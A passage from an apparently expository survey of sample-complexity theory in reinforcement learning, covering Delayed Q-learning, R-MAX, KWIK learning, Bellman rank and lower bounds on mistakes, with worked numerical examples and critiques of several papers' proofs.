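$$K_t = \Big\{(s,a) : Q_t(s,a) - \Big(R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)V_t(s')\Big) \le 3\epsilon_1\Big\}$$

The difference on the left is the Bellman residual, computed here with the true rewards and probabilities, so the agent cannot tell which pairs are known. RTDP's analysis uses a similar set, but an RTDP agent can compute its residuals because it has a model.

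Delayed Q-learning satisfies the optimism condition with no slack. If every estimate so far is at least the optimal value, then each sample r + γV(s′) is at least r + γV*(s′). The average of m samples of r + γV*(s′) is very unlikely to fall more than ε₁ below Q*(s,a), and the update adds ε₁ back, so the new estimate is very likely to be at least Q*(s,a) too.

The accuracy condition compares the agent's value estimate with the value of its greedy policy in the known state-action MDP. The two are equal at unknown pairs, and at known pairs the estimate is too high by at most 3ε₁ per step. Over the effective horizon, this error adds up to at most 3ε₁/(1−γ), and ε₁ is chosen so that this bound equals ε.

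The learning complexity condition is harder to check, because the theorem needs a limit on escapes as well as on changes. Each estimate starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.0033 per change, so it changes at most 3,000 times, and the whole table changes at most κ = 60,000 times. For the escapes, the proof shows that once the agent tries an unknown pair, it will successfully update that pair by the time it has tried the pair 2m more times.

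This is because an unknown pair's estimate is more than 3ε₁ above its true backup. With high probability, a fresh batch of samples averages less than ε₁ above that backup, so the gap is more than 2ε₁ and the update succeeds. The factor of 2 covers batches already under way. Suppose again that ε₁ = 0.1, and a pair with no reward has an estimate of 9.1 and leads to a state with an estimate of 10. The first eight of its ten samples are 0.9 × 10 = 9. Then the next state's estimate drops to 9.7, which lowers the pair's backup to 8.73 and makes the pair unknown. The last two samples are 8.73, so the average is 8.95. The gap of 0.15 is below the required 0.2, and the update fails. But because an estimate changed during the batch, the flag stays on, and the next ten samples bring the pair's estimate down to 8.83.

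There are therefore at most 2mκ escapes, and ζ = (2m+1)κ.

### Why m does not grow with the number of states

An R-MAX agent needs accurate probabilities for every next state, while a Delayed Q-learning agent needs only the average of one quantity that lies between 0 and 1 + γVmax. Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$m = \frac{(1+\gamma V_{\max})^2}{2\epsilon_1^2}\,\ln\frac{3SA(1+\kappa)}{\delta}$$

and S appears only inside the logarithm. The quantity SA(1+κ) is the largest possible number of attempted updates, 1.2 million in the running example. Without the flags there would be no such limit, and no finite m would make every attempt reliable.

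Hoeffding's inequality can't be applied directly to the samples in a batch. The table can change halfway through the batch, in ways that depend on the samples, so the values being averaged are not independent draws of one fixed quantity. The proof avoids this problem because the estimates only fall. It bounds each sample from below using V* and from above using the table as it stood when the batch began, both of which are fixed before the agent draws any of the samples.

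### What the agent pays for forgetting

Multiplying the factors as for R-MAX gives the order of the bound. Ignoring logarithms, m is of order 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴), each pair allows up to 1/(ε(1−γ)²) changes, and the general theorem multiplies the result by 1/(ε(1−γ)²). The total is

$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8}$$

against S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) for R-MAX. The R-MAX agent pays a factor of S to learn each pair's whole distribution once. The Delayed Q-learning agent learns one average, but it has to learn it again each time the values behind it have fallen far enough, which can happen 1/(ε(1−γ)²) times.

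If a state's only action gives no reward and leads back to the same state, its true value is 0. R-MAX tries the action m times and then computes the value by planning. Delayed Q-learning estimates the value as about 0.9 × 10 after its first batch, about 0.9 × 9 after its second, and so on. With the running example's ε₁, it stops lowering its estimate after 55 batches, or 4.5 billion steps, while R-MAX needs 64 million steps.

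The leading term of the bound is smaller for Delayed Q-learning than for R-MAX when S exceeds 1/(ε(1−γ)²), which is 1,000 in the running example. Constants and logarithms change this threshold substantially. The table uses the formula for m above and, for R-MAX, the previous section's formula with its constant set to 1. Both calculations use γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and two actions.

| | R-MAX, 10 states | Delayed Q, 10 states | R-MAX, a million states | Delayed Q, a million states |
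|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per batch, m | 6.4 × 10^7 | 8.1 × 10^7 | 4.0 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^8 |
| Most batches that change a pair's estimate | 1 | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Learning complexity ζ | 1.3 × 10^9 | 9.8 × 10^12 | 8.0 × 10^18 | 2.2 × 10^18 |
| Bound on mistakes | 3.5 × 10^13 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 6.1 × 10^22 |

With these constants, the bounds cross at about 260,000 states, but only if actions can lead to almost any state. If each action has only a few possible next states, R-MAX's leading term is smaller for any number of states.

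Strehl and Li acknowledged the trade-off and argued that it is a net improvement to the extent that the dependence on S and A matters most. The lasting result is the answer to Kakade's question, since no agent's worst-case bound can grow more slowly than linearly with S. Later model-free algorithms with confidence bonuses reduced the powers of 1/ε and 1/(1−γ).

### Starting from a better guess

Delayed Q-learning, like R-MAX, can start from an admissible heuristic U(s,a) that is never below Q*(s,a). Strehl and colleagues restate both bounds in terms of U. Leaving out logarithms, R-MAX's becomes

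$$\frac{V_{\max}^3\,S\,\big|\{(s,a): U(s,a)\ge V^*(s)-\epsilon\}\big|}{\epsilon^3(1-\gamma)^3}$$

and Delayed Q-learning's becomes

$$\frac{V_{\max}^3\,\sum_{(s,a)}\max\big(0,\,U(s,a)-V^*(s)\big)}{\epsilon^4(1-\gamma)^4}$$

R-MAX's bound counts the pairs that still look worth trying, and each counts in full however close its starting value is to the true value. Delayed Q-learning's bound adds up how far each starting value is above the true value, because the estimate has to fall that far in steps of ε₁. If every state has an optimal value of 9, lowering the starting estimates from 10 to 9.1 cuts the number of changes per pair from about 300 to about 30, but an R-MAX agent still tries every pair m times. The lower Vmax also reduces both bounds by roughly a quarter.

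The gain is larger in the ten-state lock, where the best state is worth 1.54. Starting at 1.54 instead of 10 reduces the bound for Delayed Q-learning by a factor of about 1,900 and the bound for R-MAX by about 270. R-MAX's bound is still about a thousand times smaller than Delayed Q-learning's.

Strehl and colleagues' sum fails when it is zero. In the one-state world with a low action paying 0.5 and a high one paying 1, starting both estimates at 10, which equals V*, is admissible. The formula then gives a bound of zero mistakes, but an agent that breaks ties in favour of the low action takes it m times, here about 61 million, before lowering its estimate. The proof limits a pair's changes to (U − V*)/ε₁, but the last change can take the estimate from just above V* to below it, so the limit should be one higher. Adding one change for every pair with U ≥ V* repairs the bound, and the advantage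 over R-MAX remains.

*Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives U from earlier tasks. If the agent has solved one MDP and knows how much the optimal value of each state-action pair can differ in a new one, the old value plus that maximum difference is a valid upper bound on the new value. For instance, if moving from the valley had value 8.18 in the old MDP and its value in the new one can differ by at most 0.5, the agent can start at 8.68.

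Some algorithms still use loose starting values. *ReversedQ* (2026) modifies an algorithm for tasks of H steps whose estimates start at twice the largest reward still obtainable, because its regret proof needs the extra margin. Halving these starting values, a one-line change, had a big effect in experiments on two MDPs.

High starting values are much harder to maintain when a neural network replaces the table. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) observes that every provably efficient model-free algorithm for tables relied on an optimistic start, while the usual way of initialising a network gives the lowest possible values if rewards are positive. Initialising the network with high values doesn't solve this, because training on familiar state-action pairs can also lower the estimates for pairs the agent has never tried.

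### Later algorithms built on Delayed Q-learning

Almost nobody runs Delayed Q-learning with the value of m that its proof requires. *DORA The Explorer* (2018), by Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein, used it as a comparison and had to set m to 10 by hand to get good performance. With m close to 1, the algorithm is little more than Q-learning with optimistic initial values.

*Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* keeps the proof and tries to shorten the wait before each update. Its agent attempts an update after every sample, with an allowance that shrinks as the batch grows, and accepts the change as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It also adds an exploration bonus that, unlike a visit count, reflects how well explored later states are. The bonus uses a second table of "E-values", an idea from *DORA*, for a copy of the world with no rewards. Every true value there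 is 0, and the entries start just below 1 and fall as the agent gains experience. Each entry also depends on the E-values of the next state, discounted by a separate factor, so an action tried many times keeps a high entry as long as it leads towards little-explored states.

The bound is the same as for Delayed Q-learning, so only the experiments can show a benefit. They used chains of states with a reward of 0.001 at the near end and 1 at the far end, where each move failed one time in five. Each number is the total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged over 300 runs.

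| Agent | 10 states | 50 states |
|---|---|---|
| Directed, E-value discount 0.99 | 7,090 | 5,581 |
| Directed, E-value discount 0.5 | 2,746 | 707 |
| Delayed Q-learning | 4,325 | 532 |
| Q-learning with random exploration | 2,435 | 3 |

Looking far ahead clearly helps on the long chain. With a discount of 0.5, though, the directed agent did worse than plain Delayed Q-learning on the short chain. The paper also concludes that the gap grows exponentially with the length of the chain, but two lengths are weak evidence for that.

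Zehfroosh and Tanner intended DDQ, their hybrid of R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning, for robots that encourage infants with special needs to move, where each child provides only a few hours of data a month. The agent updates a state-action pair's value from the pair's latest m₁ samples, as in Delayed Q-learning, and also solves a learned model whenever a pair reaches m₂ trials, as in R-MAX. The limit on DDQ's escapes is the smaller of the two algorithms' limits.

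The DDQ paper presents its bound as the smaller of the R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning bounds, but it gives R-MAX's as S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁸), with two more powers of 1/(1−γ) than in the 2009 paper. The extra powers come from the DDQ proof, which treats errors in the model as Bellman residuals that must be of order ε(1−γ), whereas R-MAX's proof allows errors of order ε in the values. In the running example, both halves of DDQ's bound have a leading term of 2 × 10^13, a hundred times that of R-MAX's 2009 bound.

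In experiments, DDQ did somewhat better than the two algorithms it combines. On a nine-state grid, with m₁ = 65 and m₂ = 175, it took 5,960 samples on average to reach near-optimal behaviour, against 6,622 for Delayed Q-learning and 6,727 for R-MAX. These are averages of ten runs with no measure of spread, so a 10% difference is weak evidence. A 50-run test on a small MDP designed to be hard to learn gave a clearer result, with DDQ taking 5,662 samples against 7,770 and 8,097 for two algorithms with better worst-case bounds. Zehfroosh and Tanner tuned all three by hand.

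*PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020) extends the method to several agents with different goals. The value of the next state becomes the value of an equilibrium between the players, and the proof again depends on the number of updates being finite. The proof also assumes that every one-step game the agents encounter has either an outcome that is best for all of them or a saddle point, but many games have neither.

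### A 2025 definition that counts no mistakes

Prashant and Easwaran (2025), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Sample-Efficiency using Local Approximation*, present Probabilistic Delayed Q-learning, with a bound of order SA/(ε³(1−γ)³) times logarithms. Read as a bound on mistakes, this would be an enormous improvement on Delayed Q-learning. But they define PAC-MDP differently. Their algorithm must, after some number of steps t that is polynomial in S and A, satisfy

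$$\Pr\big(|V_t(s) - V^*(s)| < \epsilon\big) > 1-\delta \quad\text{for every state } s$$

This concerns the accuracy of the agent's estimates at a deadline, and not how the agent behaves. Neither property implies the other.

An agent can estimate state values exactly and still act badly. In the one-state world, an agent that leaves both estimates at 10 and always takes the low action has V_t = V* = 10 from the start. It meets the 2025 definition before its first step, even though it makes a mistake on every step.

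An agent can also act optimally with inaccurate values. The R-MAX agent that gets a reward of 0.9 per step by staying in the valley will always estimate the ridge's value at 10, even if the ridge gives no reward and its true value is only 8.1.

The deadline matters too, because an agent learning from a single trajectory may first reach part of the world at any time. Results of this kind therefore need an assumption about how often the agent visits each state-action pair. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues) shows that the number of samples ordinary Q-learning needs on one trajectory grows with 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the long-run share of steps spent on the rarest pair. For an agent that chooses actions by coin flip in the 20-state lock, that share is about one in two million.

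Prashant and Easwaran assume instead that the states have distances between them and that each action moves the agent at most one unit. Distant rewards then hardly matter, so they cover the state space with small overlapping MDPs and add up the number of samples needed to learn each one. They take that number from the bound for Variance Reduced Q-learning, which, as they note, assumes a simulator. They therefore leave out the steps an agent takes to reach the states it needs to sample. Their comparison of algorithms lists such simulator bounds next to bounds on mistakes, including the one for Delayed Q-learning, as though both measured the same thing.

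Their main improvement, removing a factor of ln S, also seems to depend on a faulty step. The count of small MDPs contains the term (2S/ε) ln S, which the proof cancels by subtracting a quantity that it bounds only by ln S. In the largest case in their experiments, with S = 2,000 and ε = 0.01, the term is 400,000 times as large as what the proof subtracts.

The practical idea is simpler and doesn't depend on the bound. When an estimate changes, a Delayed Q-learning agent turns on the LEARN flags for the whole table, while their agent turns on only those within about $\log_\gamma(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$ steps of the change. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 that is 44 steps, so the restriction makes no difference in a ten-state world but could mean turning on far fewer flags in a large one. On discretised versions of Lunar Lander, a standard simulated landing task, with 50 to 2,000 states, their agent's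 values converged faster than those of Delayed Q-learning and three other algorithms. In keeping with their definition, the experiment measured the average error of the values and did not count mistakes.

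## From 2008: worlds too large for a table

Every algorithm so far relies on the agent trying the same state-action pair many times. A robot car that measures its position to the millimetre in a yard ten metres square has 100 million possible positions, and it may never occupy the same one twice. An R-MAX agent driving this car would never complete m trials of any state-action pair. Its estimates would stay at their starting values and every step would be an escape, so ζ would have no limit. But someone who has driven the car over a few metres of gravel can predict how it will behave on the next metre.

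The general theorem allows this kind of prediction, because the known set may contain state-action pairs that the agent has never tried, provided its estimates for them are accurate. The agent therefore needs a way to generalise from the pairs it has tried and a way to tell where the generalisation is reliable.

### Predict accurately or return "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this requirement into a learning model of its own, which they call KWIK. The setting is ordinary prediction. There is a set of inputs X and a class H of functions on X, and the environment secretly picks one of these functions, h*, as the target. The learner knows H, ε and δ. On each step:

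1. The environment picks an input x, in the most unhelpful way it can.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction or the symbol ⊥, which stands for "I don't know".
3. If the learner outputs a prediction that is more than ε away from h*(x), the whole run counts as a failure.
4. If the learner outputs ⊥, it receives an observation of h*(x), possibly a noisy one.

A class is KWIK-learnable if some learner fails with probability at most δ and outputs ⊥ at most B(ε,δ) times, however long it runs, where B is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

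A KWIK learner must be accurate, like Valiant's after the learning phase, but its inputs can arrive in any order, as in Littlestone's model. It gets an observation after returning ⊥ rather than after making an error, which suits an agent that never finds out about its errors. In the valley, a KWIK learner would return ⊥ for moving until it had enough evidence, which would give the agent a reason to try moving.

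The simplest KWIK learners show how much the choice of H matters. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar has n regular patrons. One of them starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another particular patron is there to keep the peace. The learner has to predict whether there will be a fight in any given group of patrons. With 20 patrons there are 1,048,576 groups, and a learner that memorises outcomes may return ⊥ once for each. But there are only 380 ways to assign the two roles. A learner that returns ⊥ only when the remaining assignments disagree eliminates at least one each time, so it returns ⊥ at most 379 times.

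### A coin and a linear function

Where observations are noisy, the learner has to average them. Suppose that the only unknown is the chance p that a coin lands heads. The learner returns ⊥ for the first T tosses and then predicts the observed frequency forever. By Hoeffding's inequality,

$$T = \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

tosses are enough, which is 185 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. This is the R-MAX agent's rule for a single unknown probability, with T in the role of m.

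Linear functions allow real generalisation. Li and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly crosses a network of roads. Each road has a known vector of three features, and its cost is the dot product of that vector with unknown weights, which are in fact (1, 2, 0). There are three routes. Each includes four roads with features (1,1,1), and they differ in the rest:

| Route | Remaining roads | True cost |
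|---|---|---|
| Top | (0,0,1) twice | 12 |
| Middle | (1,0,0) | 13 |
| Bottom | (0,1,1) and (0,0,0) | 14 |

The agent tries the middle route first, because it has the fewest roads, and observes that (1,1,1) costs 3 and (1,0,0) costs 1. Weights of (1,1,1) fit these data perfectly. An agent that adopts them estimates that the other two routes cost 14 each, so it keeps taking the middle route and never discovers its error.

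A KWIK learner checks which costs the data determine. The vector (0,1,1) is the difference between the two vectors the learner has observed, so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. The bottom route therefore costs 14, and the agent can rule it out without taking it. The vector (0,0,1) is not a combination of the observed ones, so the learner returns ⊥. The agent provisionally assumes that vector's cost is zero, takes the top route next and finds that it has the lowest cost.

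Each ⊥ adds a vector that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, and a linearly independent set in d dimensions has at most d vectors. The agent can therefore take a suboptimal route at most d times, however many roads there are.

With noisy costs, the learner needs repeated observations in each direction. Strehl and Littman gave an algorithm that returns ⊥ on the order of d³/ε⁴ times, up to logarithms. A sharper confidence bound, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved in 2011 for linear bandits, reduces this to about d²/ε². It uses a number u(x) that measures how poorly the data so far cover the direction of x, and that falls roughly as 1/n after n observations in that direction. The error of a least-squares prediction is at most about √(d·u(x)), so the learner returns ⊥ only if u(x) exceeds ε²/d. The values of u(x) over all the steps with ⊥ add up to about d, apart from a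 logarithm, so there are at most about d²/ε² such steps. For d = 3 and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is 900, while d³/ε⁴ is 270,000.

### The number of "I don't know" answers replaces ζ

KWIK-Rmax replaces the counters in R-MAX with two KWIK learners, one for rewards and one for next-state probabilities. When the agent plans, it queries both learners for every state-action pair the planner considers. If both return predictions, the model uses them. If either returns ⊥, the pair gets the highest possible value. The agent then acts greedily, and whenever it takes an action for which a learner returned ⊥, it passes the outcome to that learner.

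The planner queries the learners on many pairs far from the agent and gets no outcomes for them. The predictions are still safe to use because a KWIK learner has to be accurate on any input the environment could pick, including these pairs. The queries do not count towards B either, because they leave the learners' data unchanged.

The three conditions of the general theorem now follow almost as they did for R-MAX. The known set contains the pairs for which both learners return predictions. The simulation lemma turns accurate predictions into accurate values, and the highest possible value for all other pairs gives optimism. An escape is exactly a step on which a learner returns ⊥ and receives an observation. If the two learners have bounds B_T and B_R, there are at most B_T + B_R escapes, and the model changes only on those steps. The number of mistakes is therefore at most of the order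 of

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\Big(B_T(\epsilon_T,\delta_T)+B_R(\epsilon_R,\delta_R)\Big)$$

times logarithms. The sizes of the state and action spaces matter only if they enter B_T or B_R. A learner with a separate estimate for each pair has B_T = SAm, and KWIK-Rmax is then ordinary R-MAX.

The learners must be much more precise than the agent. In the running example, the total error in the next-state probabilities can be at most about 0.001. Even if the only unknown were the chance of reaching the ridge, the learner would have to estimate it to within 0.0005, which takes 7.4 million tosses by the coin formula instead of 185.

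### Factored worlds and moving vehicles

In many large worlds the state is a list of variables, each of which depends on only a few others. Kearns and Koller had adapted E3 to such factored MDPs in 1999. Suppose a workshop has 20 machines, each working or broken, and a machine's next condition depends on which of two actions the agent takes and on the current conditions of that machine and its two neighbours. There are 2^20 states, about a million, but only 20 × 2 × 8 = 320 unknown transition probabilities, each of which can be estimated like the bias of a coin.

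The errors of the 20 machines add up, so each probability has to be correct to within 0.000025. By Hoeffding's inequality, this requires about 7.6 billion trials of each coin, and every escape adds a trial of at least one coin that has not yet had that many. With the running example's γ, ε and δ, there are at most 2.4 × 10^12 escapes. The corresponding bound for R-MAX with a million states was 8 × 10^18.

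This calculation assumes that the agent knows which machines are neighbours. If it does not, it can run one learner for each possible structure. Li and colleagues combine k such learners in their union algorithm, which returns ⊥ whenever any learner does or two of them disagree. Without noise, each disagreement eliminates at least one learner, so the combined bound is the sum of the individual bounds plus k − 1. (The paper prints the last term with the opposite sign, which would make the bound negative for classes of one function each.) For example, one learner might assume that the target is the distance from an unknown point on a line, and another that it is a straight-line function. After observing the value 2 at x = 2 and 4 at x = 8, the learners fit |x − 4| and x/3 + 4/3. At x = 1 they predict 3 and 5/3, so the algorithm returns ⊥ again, observes 3 and drops the second learner. Diuk,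 Li and Leffler extended the idea to noisy observations in 2009 and used it to learn the structure of factored MDPs.

In the factored case, finding a good policy for 20 interacting machines can be intractable even when all 320 probabilities are known. Kearns and Koller assumed that the agent has a planning procedure. Results of this kind limit the number of mistakes but don't always limit computation, which the PAC-MDP definition also requires.

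In a continuous state space, the learner needs an assumption about how actions change the state. CORL, which Brunskill, Leffler, Li, Littman and Roy published in 2008, assumes that each action shifts the agent by a fixed offset for each type of terrain, plus Gaussian noise. The learner has to estimate one offset and one covariance matrix for every combination of terrain and action. With three terrains, four actions and a state made up of position and heading, that is 108 numbers for the whole yard. The number of mistakes grows polynomially with the dimension of the state space, while the number of cells in a grid would grow exponentially.

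The precision needed is again high. In one dimension with known noise, an error in the offset of one hundredth of the noise's standard deviation changes the predicted distribution by a total of 0.008. Reducing this to 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 2.4 million trials, but they can take place anywhere on the same terrain. No exact planning method exists for such worlds, so Brunskill and colleagues planned approximately and added the planning error to their bound. They also tested the algorithm on a robotic car driving over varied ground. Strehl and Littman's regression result covers a related class, in which the next state is a noisy linear function of known features.

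### When nearby states behave alike

A weaker assumption is that similar actions in nearby states have similar values. Pazis and Parr's C-PACE (2013) estimates the value of a state-action pair from its k nearest neighbours in the data, and adds an allowance that grows with their distance from the pair. A pair counts as known once it has k samples close enough to it.

We can bound the number of escapes by dividing the space of pairs into cells so small that any two pairs in a cell count as close. After k escapes in a cell, every pair in it is known, so the total number of escapes is at most k times the number of cells. The theorem then applies as before.

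That number can be enormous. If values change by up to 10 per unit of distance and the proof allows an error of 0.01 per step, as in the running example, cells must be about 0.001 wide. A unit square then has a million cells, and a six-dimensional cube has 10^18. If smoothness is the only assumption, the bound depends on the number of cells instead of the number of states, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. CORL avoids this only through much stronger assumptions about the world.

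Gaussian processes suit KWIK because they attach a variance to every prediction, and the variance shrinks near observed data. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Grande, Walsh and How (2014) prove that a Gaussian process learner meets the KWIK definition if it returns ⊥ wherever the variance is too high, so R-MAX with this learner is PAC-MDP. They also show that earlier model-free methods based on Gaussian processes can take exponentially many steps to find a good policy. Their model-free algorithm, DGPQ, avoids this by using the high starting values and minimum update size from Delayed Q-learning. They ran it in real time on a five-dimensional aircraft simulator.

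### What KWIK learners cannot do

Some classes that are easy to learn in the older models can't be learned efficiently in this one. An example is a vault with 20 switches that opens when certain switches are up and certain others are down, while the rest don't matter. About 250 random examples are enough for Valiant's learner to predict correctly on 90% of settings in 19 runs out of 20. A mistake-bound learner can predict "closed" until the vault first opens. That first error shows it a setting that opens the vault, and every later error rules out at least one switch that might have mattered, so it makes at most 21 errors.

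A KWIK learner is not allowed to guess. If only one setting opens the vault, the environment can present the closed ones first, and the learner has to return ⊥ for each because any of them might be the one that opens it. With 20 switches, it returns ⊥ up to 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 times. Li and colleagues had shown in 2008 that the number can be on the order of 2^(n/2) for n switches, already exponential in n.

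An agent in front of such a vault faces the same difficulty. If it has to find the setting by itself, it can do no better than try every one. The 21 errors of the mistake-bound learner do not help, because that learner is shown the exception. In other worlds the KWIK requirement is stricter than necessary. A KWIK learner must be accurate on every input, including those that could not affect the agent's best policy, so a large B does not prove that exploration is hard.

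If a teacher demonstrates one setting that works, the agent then makes at most 20 errors. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison build on this kind of help in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*. An existing method for learning from demonstrations used mistake-bound learners and did not necessarily explore. They replaced those learners with ones that combine the mistake-bound and KWIK models, so the agent can explore by itself as well as learn from the teacher.

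The KWIK definition also assumes that the target is in H. If it isn't, the learner must still limit its ⊥s, but its predictions can be wrong. This matters for nearly every application; real terrain, for example, never shifts a car by exactly constant offsets. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) allows the learner some unavoidable error. An efficient learner still yields an efficient agent under the new definition, but learning can be much slower, even for simple classes.

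### Worlds without the Markov property

The models so far assume that the current state contains everything relevant. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption. The next observation and reward may depend on the entire history, so the agent may never be in the same situation twice. Instead, they assume that the agent starts with a list of N candidate models, one of which is correct.

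Their agent keeps the models that its experience has not yet ruled out. If two of them disagree substantially about the value of some policy, the agent follows the policy with the largest disagreement and compares the return with the predictions. Because the predictions are far apart, the returns will eventually provide evidence against at least one of the models. If the remaining models agree about every policy, the agent can safely follow the best one according to any of them. With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent is not near-optimal is at most about N log² N times a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/(1−γ).

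Littlestone's learner needed at most ten errors to find the correct rule among 1,024, but no similar logarithmic bound is possible here. If the vault opens at a different setting in each of 1,024 models, a failed attempt rules out only one model. Lattimore and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. They also show that for infinite classes the essential condition is compactness, which roughly means that a finite number of models comes close to all the others.

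### Bellman rank and its successors

A linear dependence on N is not much use if the candidates are neural networks. A KWIK learner of transitions has a different problem with rich observations such as camera images, because it has to predict the whole next image, including details that don't affect the reward. Both problems led theorists to look for structure in the world that makes a large class of value functions learnable.

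Jiang, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal, Langford and Schapire (2017), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank Are PAC-Learnable*, study episodes of H steps and a class of N candidate functions f, each of which estimates action values. The Bellman error of f is its estimate minus the sum of the reward and its estimate at the next step. For each step h, a table has a row for every policy π and a column for every f, and each entry is the average Bellman error of f at step h over the situations that π reaches. The Bellman rank M is the largest rank of these tables.

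Suppose the agent sees the valley and the ridge only through a camera, and no image repeats. The average error of f under π is the chance that π is in the valley times the error of f in the valley, plus the same product for the ridge. Two numbers per policy and two per function therefore determine the whole table, so its rank is at most 2 even though there are infinitely many images.

The OLIVE algorithm repeatedly chooses the remaining function that predicts the highest return from the start of an episode and runs that function's greedy policy. If the return matches the prediction, the policy is near-optimal, because the correct function has not been discarded and the optimal return it predicts is no higher. Otherwise the chosen function must have a large average error at some step of the episode. OLIVE collects data at that step and discards every function whose error is large on those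 data.

The number of cycles is limited for the same reason as in the road network. The surviving functions have almost no error on the rows of the table that the agent has already tested. If a new row were a combination of those, the chosen function would have almost no error on it either. Each failure therefore adds a new direction, and at each step of the episode there is room for about M of them. With returns of at most 1, OLIVE needs on the order of

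$$\frac{M^2 H^3 A}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

episodes, up to further logarithms. For the camera example with H = 10, A = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 candidate functions, that is about 8 million. Unlike the bound for general environments, it grows only with the logarithm of N.

In 2008, Li and colleagues listed as an open problem whether some "dimension" of a class determines its KWIK bound. Russo and Van Roy's eluder dimension, from 2013, comes close to an answer. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which no input's value follows from the values of earlier inputs. For linear functions of d variables, it is about d. With noise-free observations, a KWIK learner never has to return ⊥ more times than the eluder dimension.

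Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021) combined the two ideas in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*. Their measure applies the eluder dimension to Bellman errors, and it is small whenever the Bellman rank or the ordinary eluder dimension of the value functions is small. The regret of their algorithm, GOLF, grows with the square root of the number of episodes. GOLF also requires completeness, the condition that applying the Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class.

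With these results the type of guarantee changed.

| Result | What the bound grows with | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| KWIK-Rmax, including CORL | The number of ⊥s | A limit on mistakes |
| C-PACE and DGPQ | The number of cells that cover the space | A limit on mistakes |
| Lattimore and colleagues | The number of models N | A limit on mistakes |
| OLIVE | Bellman rank and ln N | A near-optimal output policy |
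| GOLF | Bellman-eluder dimension and ln N | Low regret, and from it an output policy |

OLIVE's guarantee is close to Fiechter's, since every episode begins with a reset and the agent's rewards during learning do not count. GOLF's regret bound also yields an output policy, because a policy picked at random from those it used is near-optimal on average. Neither result covers a single run without resets, although later Uniform-PAC bounds again limit the number of mistakes for some kinds of function approximation.

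A small Bellman rank or Bellman-eluder dimension is sufficient for learning but not necessary. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster, Bai, Jiang and Kakade, 2023) shows that GOLF also succeeds if a single data distribution covers everything any policy can reach. The agent does not need to know this distribution, and neither of the older measures fully captures the condition. The decision-estimation coefficient of Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin (2021) gives lower bounds on regret as well as upper bounds.

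Computation remains a harder problem than data. Dann and colleagues proved in 2018 that OLIVE cannot run on the standard optimisation routines that theorists usually assume, so it would not meet the PAC-MDP limit on computation per step either. In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025), Rohatgi and Foster study worlds like the camera example, with a few hidden states behind the images. They identify a form of regression on pairs of observations that is both necessary and sufficient for efficient exploration there, under a mild condition. They also give evidence that the corresponding routine is not enough in the broader class where transitions only need to have low rank.

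## From 2003 to today: how many mistakes are unavoidable

In the running example, the upper bound on mistakes is about 3.5 × 10^13 for R-MAX and about 2.7 × 10^17 for Delayed Q-learning. A lower bound limits how far a better algorithm could reduce these numbers. Under such a bound, for every algorithm there is some world of a given size in which the algorithm makes at least a certain number of mistakes, with probability at least δ.

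For deterministic worlds, Kakade's upper bound of SAH mistakes has a matching lower bound, which the combination lock illustrates. Suppose the correct action in every state is the last one the agent tries. We can assume this because the choice of world may depend on the algorithm. The failures then take (A−1)S(S+1)/2 steps in total. With 20 states, ten actions and a horizon of 20 steps, that is 1,890 steps, against an upper bound of 4,000.

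Random worlds left a much larger gap. Strehl and colleagues translate Kakade's lower bound to discounted rewards and get, up to a constant,

$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

which is about 60,000 for the running example.

### Many copies of a close contest

Kakade's bound grows with 1/ε, which is typical of the number of trials needed to find a rare event. If an action reaches a rich state one time in a hundred, the agent needs about a hundred trials to discover this, and halving the chance doubles the number. Detecting a small difference between two moderate probabilities takes more data. Telling a coin with a 0.51 chance of heads from a fair one takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 tosses, and halving the difference quadruples the number.

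Strehl and colleagues built their 2009 lower bound from contests of this second kind. With the running example's numbers, eight of the ten states each contain the same problem. One action always gives a reward of 0.6. The other gives 1 with probability 0.5 or 0.7, and otherwise 0. If there are more than two actions, at most one has the 0.7 probability. The two remaining states only send the agent to one of the eight at random, so what it learns in one state doesn't help it in the others.

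The proof relies on a 2004 theorem of Mannor and Tsitsiklis that any method needs on the order of (A/ε²) ln(1/δ) trials to find a near-best action among A actions in a bandit problem with probability 1−δ. If an agent could guarantee at most n wrong choices in one of the eight states, we could solve the bandit problem by running the agent for 2n+1 visits to that state and picking the action it took most often. So n must also be at least on the order of (A/ε²) ln(1/δ).

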